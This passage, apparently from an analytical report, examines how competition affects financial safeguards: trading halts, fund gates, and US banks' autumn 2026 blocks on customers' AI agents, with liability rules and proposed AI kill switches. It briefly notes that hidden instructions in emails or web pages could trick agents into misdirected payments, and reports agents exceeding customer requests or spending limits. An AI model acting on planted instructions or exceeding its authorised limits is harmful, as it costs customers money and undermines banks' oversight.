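European markets give less reason to fear migration. Gomber, Haferkorn and colleagues (2013) found that when Germany's Xetra paused trading in a share, trading conditions on a rival platform worsened and recovered only after Xetra reopened. When a technical fault closed Euronext's markets in Paris, Amsterdam and several other cities for about three hours in October 2020, trading in the same shares on other platforms largely stopped too. Dealers use the main exchange's price to set their own, and many stop offering to trade when they can't see it. A dominant exchange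 can therefore pause without losing much business, but a halt is riskier for an exchange with rivals of similar size.

### Crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges fit that description, and no common rule halts trading on all of them at once. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000 within the day. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. As their collateral ran low, the exchanges' software closed their positions by selling them, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales, as in Britain's bond crisis. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. More than half of the total came from one exchange, Hyperliquid.

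One exchange could not easily have stopped this by pausing alone. Suppose a trader puts up $10 to hold $100 of bitcoin, and her exchange halts when her holding is worth $95. If the price elsewhere falls to $85 before it reopens, she has lost $15 and the exchange can recover only $10 from her. Had it kept trading, it could have sold her bitcoin at around $91 and lost nothing. Customers who had bought on one exchange and sold on another to balance their risk would also be unable to trade the half held on the paused exchange. An exchange that pauses alone is like the fund that loses 20 per cent in the game. If all the exchanges paused together, nobody could trade at the lower price in the meantime, though the price might still fall that far when they reopened.

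Speed also caused an expensive accident. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token meant to be worth a dollar dropped to about 65 cents but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so it closed positions that other exchanges would have left open. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation but kept most of its customers and remained the largest exchange.

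Regulated markets are meanwhile giving up one of their pauses, the weekend close. CME's bitcoin futures have price limits and, at the time, closed every weekend. That Friday, they closed about ten minutes after the president's announcement. A week earlier, CME had said it planned to trade them around the clock from 2026 because clients wanted to manage their risks at any hour. This supports the claim that competition erodes safeguards, although CME kept its price limits.

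### What it costs to shut a gate

Investment funds that refuse withdrawals later have to ask the same investors for new money. Aiken, Clifford and Ellis (2015), in *Hedge Funds and Discretionary Liquidity Restrictions*, studied hedge funds that restricted withdrawals during the financial crisis. Firms that had done so found it harder to raise money afterwards and were more likely to cut their fees. Investors may have been partly punishing them for poor returns rather than for the restrictions, since funds in trouble are the ones that restrict withdrawals.

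New money can be expensive for a fund that limits withdrawals. BREIT, a property fund run by the investment firm Blackstone, began doing so in November 2022. Two months later the University of California agreed to invest $4 billion, and Blackstone promised it a return of at least 11.25 per cent a year for six years, backed by $1 billion of Blackstone's own holding in the fund. If BREIT earned 5 per cent, the shortfall would be about $250 million a year, and the $1 billion would last four years. By early 2024 BREIT had recovered enough to meet all withdrawal requests, without having to sell its buildings in a hurry.

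Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, faced the same decision in 2026. In February, Blue Owl ended regular withdrawals from one fund and raised cash by selling $1.4 billion of loans from three of its funds. The loans sold for almost their full value, but Blue Owl's share price fell. In March, investors asked to withdraw 9.3 per cent of BlackRock's HLEND fund, which paid out only its normal quarterly limit of 5 per cent. Blackstone's BCRED fund received requests for 7.9 per cent. Blackstone raised the limit, and the firm and its staff put in about $400 million so that the fund could pay everyone. A manager that spends its own money to avoid a gate must think the gate would cost it more. No prime money market fund used its gate in March 2020 either.

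Investors seem to mind a restriction less if they agreed to it at the start. Aragon (2007) found that hedge funds that lock up new investors' money for a period earned 4 to 7 percentage points more a year than funds that don't, largely because they could hold assets that are hard to sell. For those funds, slow withdrawals are a selling point. Managers damage their reputations when they promise easy access and then take it away, and most bank accounts promise easy access.

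### Banks close their accounts to outside agents

Banks faced this choice in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, on 8 September, and within ten days it was the most popular app in Apple's store, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits*. On 22 September the S&P 500's bank index fell by 3 per cent and shares in the broker Charles Schwab fell by 6.1 per cent. Carew reports in *Financial stocks fall with AI and flattening yield curve in focus* that investors were worried about competition from Muse, delays to AI-related share sales, and the shrinking gap between short-term and long-term interest rates, which reduces what banks earn from lending.

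The pattern of losses that day suggests that Muse mattered. According to 鲍's Chinese market report, *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪*, JPMorgan fell 3.4 per cent and Wells Fargo 3.9 per cent. A Goldman Sachs basket of companies that profit from customers' inertia, including insurers, phone companies and travel sites, fell 2.6 per cent. Interest rates alone would not explain why those companies fell too.

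The restrictions began three weeks later. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes what four of the institutions did, and the table also includes Bank of America and Morgan Stanley.

| Institution | Rule for outside agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, 13 October | May not log in with a customer's password or move money | Reading balances through approved data services such as Plaid |
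| Bank of America, 14 October | Limited access to consumer deposits until it is clear who pays for mistakes | Shopping with its cards |
| Citigroup, 16 October | May not log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Reading some data through approved services, and shopping with its cards |
| Charles Schwab, 16 October | May not move clients' money | Schwab is building controlled connections for reading data |
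| Morgan Stanley, by 22 October | May not use its platforms | – |
| Wells Fargo, from 24 November | No ban, but customers bear the risk of anything an agent does | Use of an account at the customer's own risk |

### Security or cheap deposits?

The banks say they are protecting customers. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told analysts that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The concern has a sound technical basis. As National Law Review explains, an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer. It can do everything the customer can, the bank cannot give it a lower limit, and no separate record shows which of them made a payment. A fraudster could also trick the agent into paying the wrong person by hiding instructions in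 an email or web page it reads.

So far, however, the known harm is small. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* describes reports that some agents had tried to go beyond what customers asked, but no confirmed case of a customer losing money. Morgan Stanley blocked agents without having seen a rogue one on its systems. A bank doesn't have to wait for customers to lose money before it blocks agents, but the evidence of danger was thinner than "rogue agents" implies.

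The banks also had a lot of income to protect. The Paypers (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 per cent on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. That is an extreme case, since customers keep much of this money to pay bills, but if agents moved only a tenth of it, the cost would still be almost $5 billion a year. Slok had published his warning about cheap deposits two weeks before JPMorgan's announcement, and Dimon was answering an analyst's question about the risk that AI agents pose to banks, according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026).

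JPMorgan was meanwhile building a tool to do part of what outside agents might do. Smart Cash forecasts a customer's spending and moves spare money from her checking account into better-paying products at JPMorgan's brokerage. A separate article by The Paypers (2026) says the bank began a pilot in the weeks before it announced its block. The pilot looks like an attempt to keep customers from going elsewhere for the service, though JPMorgan did not invent the tool in response to Muse. Banking Dive had described it as already in testing by the end of May, more than three months before Muse appeared. JPMorgan also loses some of its cheapest deposits through Smart Cash. A bank that cared only about keeping those deposits would not offer it, but losing a deposit to its own brokerage is better than losing the customer.

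The way banks treat credit cards helps show whether they restrict agents for security or to protect their deposits. When an agent shops with a card, the bank earns a fee and keeps its deposits. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents were using cards from Bank of America, Citigroup and Capital One, while all three had restricted agents' access to deposit accounts, so the banks were stricter where they could lose cheap deposits. But card payments are also easier to dispute than transfers, so a bank that cared only about security might do the same. JPMorgan blocked agents from using its cards as well, which protecting deposits cannot explain. Amazon, which has no deposits, blocked Muse from its shop in September, although it too has reason to keep customers from shopping through someone else's software.

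Both motives were probably at work, and both favored the same decision. It will be easier to tell which mattered more once a safe connection exists. A bank worried mainly about security should then let outside agents move money on the same terms as its own tools, perhaps with a spending limit and a customer's approval for large transfers. A bank protecting its deposits would delay, or charge so much that outside agents could not compete. JPMorgan has set no timetable. In a similar dispute in 2025, it wanted to charge Plaid for customers' data, and PYMNTS notes that Plaid ended up paying for access.

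### Why the banks did not race to open up

Most of these institutions tightened their rules within ten days of each other, whereas the game predicts that rivals will drop a safeguard one after another. The reason is that a large bank loses money if it drops this safeguard. Suppose a bank pays no interest on 30 of every 100 in deposits, and agents would move 10 of that if it let them in. Replacing the money at 3 per cent would cost the bank 0.3 a year. Each large bank is better off keeping agents out whatever the others do, so no regulator has to penalise it for letting them in. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence about whether banks would keep safeguards that only cost them money, such as holding more cash.

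A small bank that already pays 3 per cent on its deposits has much less to lose by letting agents in. If doing so attracts another 10 in deposits, and the bank earns 1 per cent on them after paying interest, it gains 0.1 a year. Yang, in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, reports that some smaller banks are already opening up while JPMorgan and others restrict access. TheBlaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reprints a statement in which the investor David Sacks says the card company American Express is an authorised connection in Muse, and praises the arrangement because customers can limit or withdraw an agent's access. So the pressure in the game exists, but it comes from firms with few cheap deposits.

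Outside companies are also finding ways around the blocks. The payments company Stripe lets an agent pay a shop with a one-time virtual card, then charges the customer's own card, which can be from JPMorgan. Mint quotes the president of a card technology company who thinks banks can slow agents down for a year or two but cannot stop people using them. He has an interest in saying so because he sells the technology, but executives at other large banks also said agents were very difficult to spot.

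By November, Citigroup, Citizens and PNC had rewritten their terms so that anything an agent does with a customer's permission counts as the customer's own action, even if the agent errs or someone hacks it, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. JPMorgan's similar terms take effect in January 2027. Such terms may make people more careful about sharing passwords, but they also reduce what a bank loses when an agent goes wrong. In the two-fund game, the cost of a firm's own accidents can make it keep a safeguard, so a bank that has passed those costs to its customers has less reason to keep agents out.

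JPMorgan is also preparing to deal with agents it can identify. In a test with the South Korean company Hyundai Card, a Hyundai Card agent asked a JPMorgan agent for a currency trade to keep the company's euro account topped up, and the two agents completed it with no person directly involved. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *JP Morgan* (2026) reports that the companies plan more complex trials in the first half of 2027, in which several agents would negotiate and pay each other. The JPMorgan manager in charge said that building the technology was fairly simple compared with setting the rules and limits. If the service reaches the market, corporate treasurers, the kind of customers who ran on Silicon Valley Bank, could have working agents before households do.

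### Have customers moved?

No report so far shows customers leaving a bank because it blocked their agents. Schwab said it stopped 10 to 20 attempts to move money each week, which is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. In a survey by PYMNTS, only 35 per cent of consumers said they would let an agent use their saved payment details. Davies, in *Meta's AI bot won't revolutionise your finances*, expects habits of caution and inertia to be hard to overcome even for card rewards, where people have little to lose. A Citigroup analyst quoted by PYMNTS also expects deposits to shift only gradually.

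Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told analysts on 14 October that customers had already moved the cash they wanted to invest and that checking balances were still growing. He has an interest in investors believing this, but it is plausible for money that people need for rent and bills. Inertia keeps some of the other money in place. Money Talks News' *Bank of America’s CEO Says Customers Can Get ‘4%+’ on Spare Cash* (2026) calculates that someone with $20,000 in an average savings account could earn about $660 a year more in a large money market fund. People could collect that difference before Muse existed, and many did not. A saver who has passed up that much is unlikely to change banks just because hers blocks an agent, unless the new bank's agent offers to do all the work of moving.

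## What would make dropping safeguards costly?

The large banks that shut out AI agents were also protecting their cheap deposits, but most safeguards do nothing for a firm's profits in an ordinary year. Someone outside the firm therefore has to make dropping them expensive. Regulators can fine the firm, courts can make it pay for damage, and exchanges or banks can refuse to deal with it. The American market-wide trading halt shows that outside pressure can work, because it has lasted since 1988 even though the exchanges that apply it compete for orders every day.

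### One halt for every American exchange

No exchange decides for itself whether to stop trading. Shared data systems that combine prices from all the exchanges track the S&P 500 and send out the halt message, according to Cboe's *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025). Each exchange then halts the shares listed on it, and the others stop trading them too. Options and American index futures stop at the same time. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) adds that FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, halts off-exchange trading.

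An exchange that stayed open during a trading halt would break its own rules, and it could not change them quietly because it must file rule changes with the SEC. Its rivals therefore don't have to worry that it will take their orders while they are closed.

The SEC's order in the Federal Register (2022) shows that the trading halt has become much shorter since 1988. When the SEC made the current version permanent in 2022, it found the evidence that halts calm markets inconclusive, though they did not appear to have done harm. The rule has survived because it binds everyone, even though nobody has proved that it works. The New York Stock Exchange agreed to take part in all industry-wide tests of the halt, and to report to the SEC with the other exchanges within six months of any new halt.

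### Where the halt stops

The American trading halt covers shares and linked products on American venues during regular trading hours. People can trade in many places it does not cover.

| Where people trade | American rule | European Union rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rival exchanges at home | One trigger halts them all | Each sets its own halts, and authorities can extend a halt on a share's main exchange to other venues |
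| Foreign exchanges | None, unless the foreign regulator copies the halt | None outside the EU |
| Overnight | Price bands of at least 20%, with no automatic pause | Each venue's own halts, whenever it is open |
| Crypto exchanges | No common halt | Platforms must reject orders beyond preset price and size limits, but there is no common halt |
| Tokenised shares | Share rules on American exchanges, none on foreign platforms | Share-trading rules, with some exemptions for approved pilot platforms |

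Overnight trading is changing fastest. *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) lists five American exchanges with conditional approval to trade from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting 6 December 2026. Four smaller platforms already trade at night. They handle about 0.9 per cent of American share volume, but that volume more than quadrupled in a year, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

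The new night-time price limits are loose. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the lower band is 20 per cent below the closing price or the last price at 7.45 p.m., whichever is lower. If a share closes at $100 and news takes it down to $90 by 7.45 p.m., it can fall to $72 overnight, 28 per cent below its close. Each band must also be at least $3 from the reference price, or $1 for shares that close below $1. A $10 share can therefore fall by 30 per cent, and a $2 share has no effective floor. Reaching a band doesn't trigger a pause, but the share's main exchange can halt trading in it for the rest of the night.

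American index futures keep their tighter overnight limit of 7 per cent, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. A program that can't sell S&P 500 futures below that limit could instead sell a fund that tracks the same index, because the fund's band is 20 per cent. Subrahmanyam warns that a halt in one market may push traders into a substitute, and the same could happen here.

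Competition helped create the night sessions. Mondaq's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* reports that Nasdaq wanted longer hours partly to compete with digital-asset platforms that never close. But the exchanges themselves asked for the overnight bands. Members of the LULD Plan, which runs the single-share price bands, noted in a letter that they could have opened at night without the new limits. The night platforms already used their own 20 per cent bands. Rivals may accept a safeguard if it binds all of them and loses them little business.

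A foreign exchange need not stop when New York does, even if it trades the same company's shares. Some regulators choose to stop trading too, as Canada's does whenever the American circuit breaker is triggered. It did so in March 2020. The two countries' markets are so closely linked that American sellers would probably rush to Toronto if it stayed open. The European Union relies on coordination among its members. When an exchange that handles much of a share's trading halts that share, it must tell its national authority, which can consider with other authorities whether to stop trading elsewhere.

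Crypto is the largest gap because its exchanges are spread across many countries, and some trading systems have no operating company that a regulator could order to halt trading. Even on Cboe's regulated futures exchange, bitcoin and ether futures keep trading through a market-wide halt. AI agents already make payments in crypto. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* reports that AI systems have made more than 138 million transactions over x402, mostly tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models.

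Tokenised shares, which are digital tokens that represent shares or track their prices, could carry that gap into the stock market. In June 2025 Robinhood began offering European customers tokens that track American shares around the clock on weekdays. During an American trading halt, the issuer of such a token cannot easily buy or sell the real share, so it may stop trading the token or offer a poor price. But if other buyers remained, frightened holders could still sell their tokens during the halt, and the shares might then reopen near the tokens' lower price.

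### Fines for brokers and trading firms

Since 2011, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 has required American brokers to apply pre-trade limits and to control those limits themselves. The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges enforce the rule. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, places similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. They must test their programs, watch them in real time and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. National regulators enforce these duties and can fine a firm up to a tenth of its yearly turnover.

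Neither law requires a person to approve each trade. A fund could drop human approval and still comply, provided its automatic limits worked.

Fines so far have varied widely relative to the firms' losses. Knight Capital paid the SEC $12 million in 2013 for the failure that had cost it more than $460 million. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 for the mistaken share sale of 2022, and Germany's regulator added about €13 million. Together, those fines exceeded the roughly $48 million Citigroup had lost on the trade.

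These fines would not have changed the outcome of the two-fund game. A fund with $10 billion gains $50 million a year by dropping approval while its rival keeps it. A fine deters the fund only if

q × F > G,

where q is the yearly chance of being fined, F is the fine and G is the yearly gain. Suppose the regulator acts only after an accident, which happens in 5 per cent of years. The British fine, about $78 million, then costs the fund an average of $3.9 million a year, far below the gain of $50 million. Even a $460 million accident adds only $23 million a year on average. A regulator that inspected every fund each year and caught half the offenders could deter them with fines of just over $100 million.

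Firms can also technically follow the rule without serving its purpose. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 partly because it had set its limits too high. It allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. Human approval also does little good if the person approving can't tell which warning matters. At Citigroup, the trader saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling, and could dismiss them all.

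### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

Liability attaches a financial cost to errors even if no regulator catches them. For ordinary electronic payments, American law usually limits a consumer's loss to $50 if she promptly reports a lost or stolen card or password. The limit doesn't protect her from someone she gave her password to, at least until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. Congress passed that law in 1978, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Banks' new terms treat anything an agent does with permission as the customer's own action, but a contract cannot take away the rights the law gives consumers.

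Officials have not settled who should pay for losses caused by AI agents. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Rebekah Jurata, nominated for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position when a senator asked her. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Breeden says Britain's Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should deal with agents. The European Union requires banks to refund unauthorised payments quickly and usually limits the customer's loss to €50. But it is still unclear what a customer has authorised when she gives an agent a broad instruction.

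Who pays for an agent's errors affects who has a reason to be careful. If the customer pays, she may refuse to use an agent with access to her savings. If the AI company pays, it will spend more on preventing errors, and if the bank pays, it will add checks or keep agents out. The AI company can usually fix a faulty model most cheaply, but only the bank can stop a payment after the agent has requested it. Splitting the cost between the company and the bank would give both a reason to prevent errors.

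However, liability for mistakes would do little to stop a bank run. An agent that follows its owner's instruction to withdraw her money from a failing bank has made no mistake, and she has no reason to sue. The harm falls on the bank and the depositors who stay, but letting them sue those who left would defeat the purpose of a deposit that customers can withdraw at any time.

A stronger duty to customers could even speed up a run. Senator Mark Warner wants agents with access to bank accounts to owe their users "fiduciary-like duties of care", according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*. A fiduciary must put the client's interests first, so an agent under that duty could hardly leave an uninsured balance in a bank that might fail to protect other depositors. Its maker might also be sued if the agent acted too slowly. The duty would still give agents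 good reason to ignore obvious hoaxes and check whether deposits are insured.

### Conditions for access

A bank or exchange can cut off a customer much faster than a court can order compensation. European exchanges must require members to test their algorithms and must be able to cancel a member's orders. Clearing houses can demand more collateral from a firm whose positions have become dangerous, or stop accepting its trades. These threats work best when a firm has no alternative provider, which is more likely with a main exchange or clearing house than with a bank.

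Barr's conditions for agents in bank accounts (identity checks, consent for each specific action and technical limits) would also work by controlling access. Infobae reports that he also wants rules requiring agents to respect norms and values. The first problem is identifying agents. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for someone, according to National Law Review. It will help identify agents whose makers use it, but not those run by fraudsters.

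BTC-ECHO reports that tests have cast doubt on whether agents keep to their spending limits. The bank should therefore enforce a limit in its own systems, where the agent cannot change it.

Consent for each action would slow a run more than any of Barr's other conditions. European payment law already comes close to requiring it. Customers must usually confirm an online payment with two forms of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation must be tied to the amount and the recipient. But banks may skip this step for recipients the customer has marked as trusted. A careful saver might well mark her own account at another bank as trusted, and her agent would send the money there in a run.

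In her June 2026 speech, Breeden called "relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions" unrealistic. Her view and Barr's conflict less for large bank transfers than for trading. An agent may place thousands of orders in a morning, but even a large company moves most of its savings out of a bank only a few times a year. A bank could let agents pay small bills freely and ask a person to approve anything large. In a run, that person might panic and approve every withdrawal, but large withdrawals would still have to wait until the person was awake.

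### When the law requires banks to let services in

Other laws make it harder for a bank to refuse access. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, issued a rule requiring banks to share customers' account data for free with services the customers chose. The bureau wanted customers to use safer connections instead of giving their passwords to outside companies. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky later blocked enforcement.

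The rule has been unresolved since then, and the first deadline for large banks passed in April 2026 without taking effect. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review, according to National Law Review. The bureau has yet to decide whether banks may charge for access and who may act for a customer.

The 2024 rule gave outside services the right to read data but not to order payments from the bank. That data included the account details needed to set up a payment, which another bank can use to pull money out. An agent blocked at JPMorgan might therefore ask a customer's new bank to collect her money instead. Such transfers move through the ACH network, so they take longer and banks can limit them.

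European law goes further and has, since 2018, required banks in the EU to let licensed payment services start transfers for customers who agree to it. Banks cannot require a contract or an extra fee for this. A bank can refuse a particular service if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report the refusal to its regulator. A bank in the EU therefore could not simply copy JPMorgan's ban if the agent worked through a licensed service.

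The law removes one safeguard but adds others. A licensed service must identify itself to the bank, and the customer normally has to confirm the payment. If a ban on these services led people to share passwords instead, they could be less safe than with a supervised connection. But these protections guard against fraud, not runs. If thousands of customers confirm genuine withdrawals through licensed services, a bank has no evidence of fraud that would let it refuse them. An emergency power to slow payments from every service at once would close this gap, but it would carry the same risk of a pre-emptive run as any other gate.

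### Making risky deposits more expensive

Supervisors could charge banks for the risk before an accident or a run happens. If agents can move deposits without asking anyone, supervisors could require the bank to assume it would lose a larger share of those deposits in a crisis.

The bank in the earlier liquidity example has 60 in uninsured company deposits, and the rule assumes that 40 per cent, or 24, will leave within 30 days. If supervisors doubled the rate for deposits that agents can withdraw freely, and all 60 were in that group, the bank would need another 24 in liquid assets. If those assets earned 1 percentage point less than loans, holding them would cost the bank 0.24 a year for every 100 in deposits. The bank could avoid this cost by requiring customers to approve large withdrawals.

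That charge applies every year, whereas a fine applies only if somebody gets caught. It also gives the bank more cash to meet withdrawals in a run. Higher capital requirements help by making the owners risk more of their own money, but capital is not cash, so it does not help a bank meet immediate withdrawals.

Banks would have reasons to understate how many customers use agents, and they may not know the number, because a company can give an agent its password or have a person approve everything the agent does without checking it. Deposits could also move to stablecoins and funds that face no such charge. The requirement may not last, either. The Federal Reserve relaxed its liquidity rule for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size four years before that bank failed. Rivals who all dislike a rule can lobby together to weaken it, even if none can escape it alone.

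### A kill switch for AI models

In the same June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if ...". The Bank of England can research the idea in its simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank, but it was not yet a plan. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, saw the speech as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

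Such a switch would first have to detect a faulty model. A switch that reacts only to falling prices is an ordinary circuit breaker, and one that reacts to many programs selling together may stop them even when they are all responding correctly to bad news.

When faults are rare, false alarms are likely. Suppose 20 sudden sell-offs happen in a decade, and faulty AI models cause one of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of faults and wrongly reacts to 10 per cent of the other sell-offs would on average produce 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. Checking whether the trading programs share an AI model would help, but current records are not designed for that. EU rules make firms record which algorithm made each trading decision, but those records may not show that two firms' algorithms depend on the same model.

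The authorities would also have to decide whom to stop. Halting everyone is simplest and leaves no rival to take the trades, but it penalizes careful firms too. Stopping only the users of one model is fairer, if the authorities can identify them, but some of those users may be the market's remaining buyers. In the flash crash of 2010, many firms' trading programs shut off automatically, which left individual shares with almost no bids. A firm could avoid the switch by moving to another model as soon as it expected trouble, or by trading from a country that had not adopted the switch.

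Open positions are the hardest part of stopping an agent. Suppose an agent holds £100 million of gilts and has sold futures to protect against a fall in their price. It starts closing both positions, but the switch stops it when it has bought back half the futures and sold none of the gilts. If gilts then fall by 10 per cent, the firm loses £10 million on the gilts and gains only about £5 million on the remaining futures. With all the futures still in place, the gain would have roughly offset the loss.

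Authorities could let a stopped agent make trades that reduce its risk. The firm in the example could then sell the half of its gilts that its futures no longer protect. But many crashes consist largely of firms selling to reduce their risk, so the exception could let through the orders that caused the emergency. A more cautious design would cancel waiting orders, give people at each firm a few minutes to check its positions, and reopen the market with an auction. Lenders would have to extend their collateral deadlines during the pause, or the firms might need to sell before they were allowed to.

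International agreement would make such a switch harder to avoid. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the largest economies, began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Seers reports that the FSB said AI agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight and called for tighter safeguards against their risks. But the FSB cannot fine a firm or shut down a program. Each country would have to write the practices into its own rules, and a country that wanted to attract trading firms might delay.

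### Do common rules create common weaknesses?

A rule that binds every firm stops them from undercutting each other, but it can also make them fail in the same way. AI adds to that risk. In slides for a European conference, Gambacorta warns that when a few suppliers provide the models and data, users behave more alike. If regulators also made every firm install the same limit, all their programs might sell at the same moment.

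Suppose ten funds must each sell when the market has fallen by a set amount, and each fund's sale lowers prices by another 0.2 percentage points. If all ten have a threshold of 5 per cent, a fall of 5 per cent grows to 7 per cent. If their thresholds are instead spaced one point apart from 1 to 10 per cent, five funds sell at first and push the fall to 6 per cent. The sixth then sells, and the fall stops at 6.2 per cent. But varied thresholds make a smaller fall worse. A fall of 4 per cent grows to 4.8 per cent, whereas no fund would have sold with the common threshold.

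Shared equipment can fail as well. In August 2013 a fault in the system that distributes prices for Nasdaq-listed shares halted trading in those shares on all American exchanges for about three hours. Breeden points to the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disrupted companies around the world in 2024. A central kill switch would also attract hackers, who could trigger it to close a market or disable it to keep the market open in a crisis.

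The objection is strongest against rules that tell every firm how to trade or which software to use. It is weaker against a common halt, because if exchanges stopped at different prices, sellers would move to whichever was still open. Regulators can require every firm to have a tested limit without setting the same one for all. They could also require banks to get a customer's approval before an agent makes a large transfer, but let each bank choose how to ask. A fault in one bank's system would then not block withdrawals at the others, and no bank could win customers by skipping the approval.
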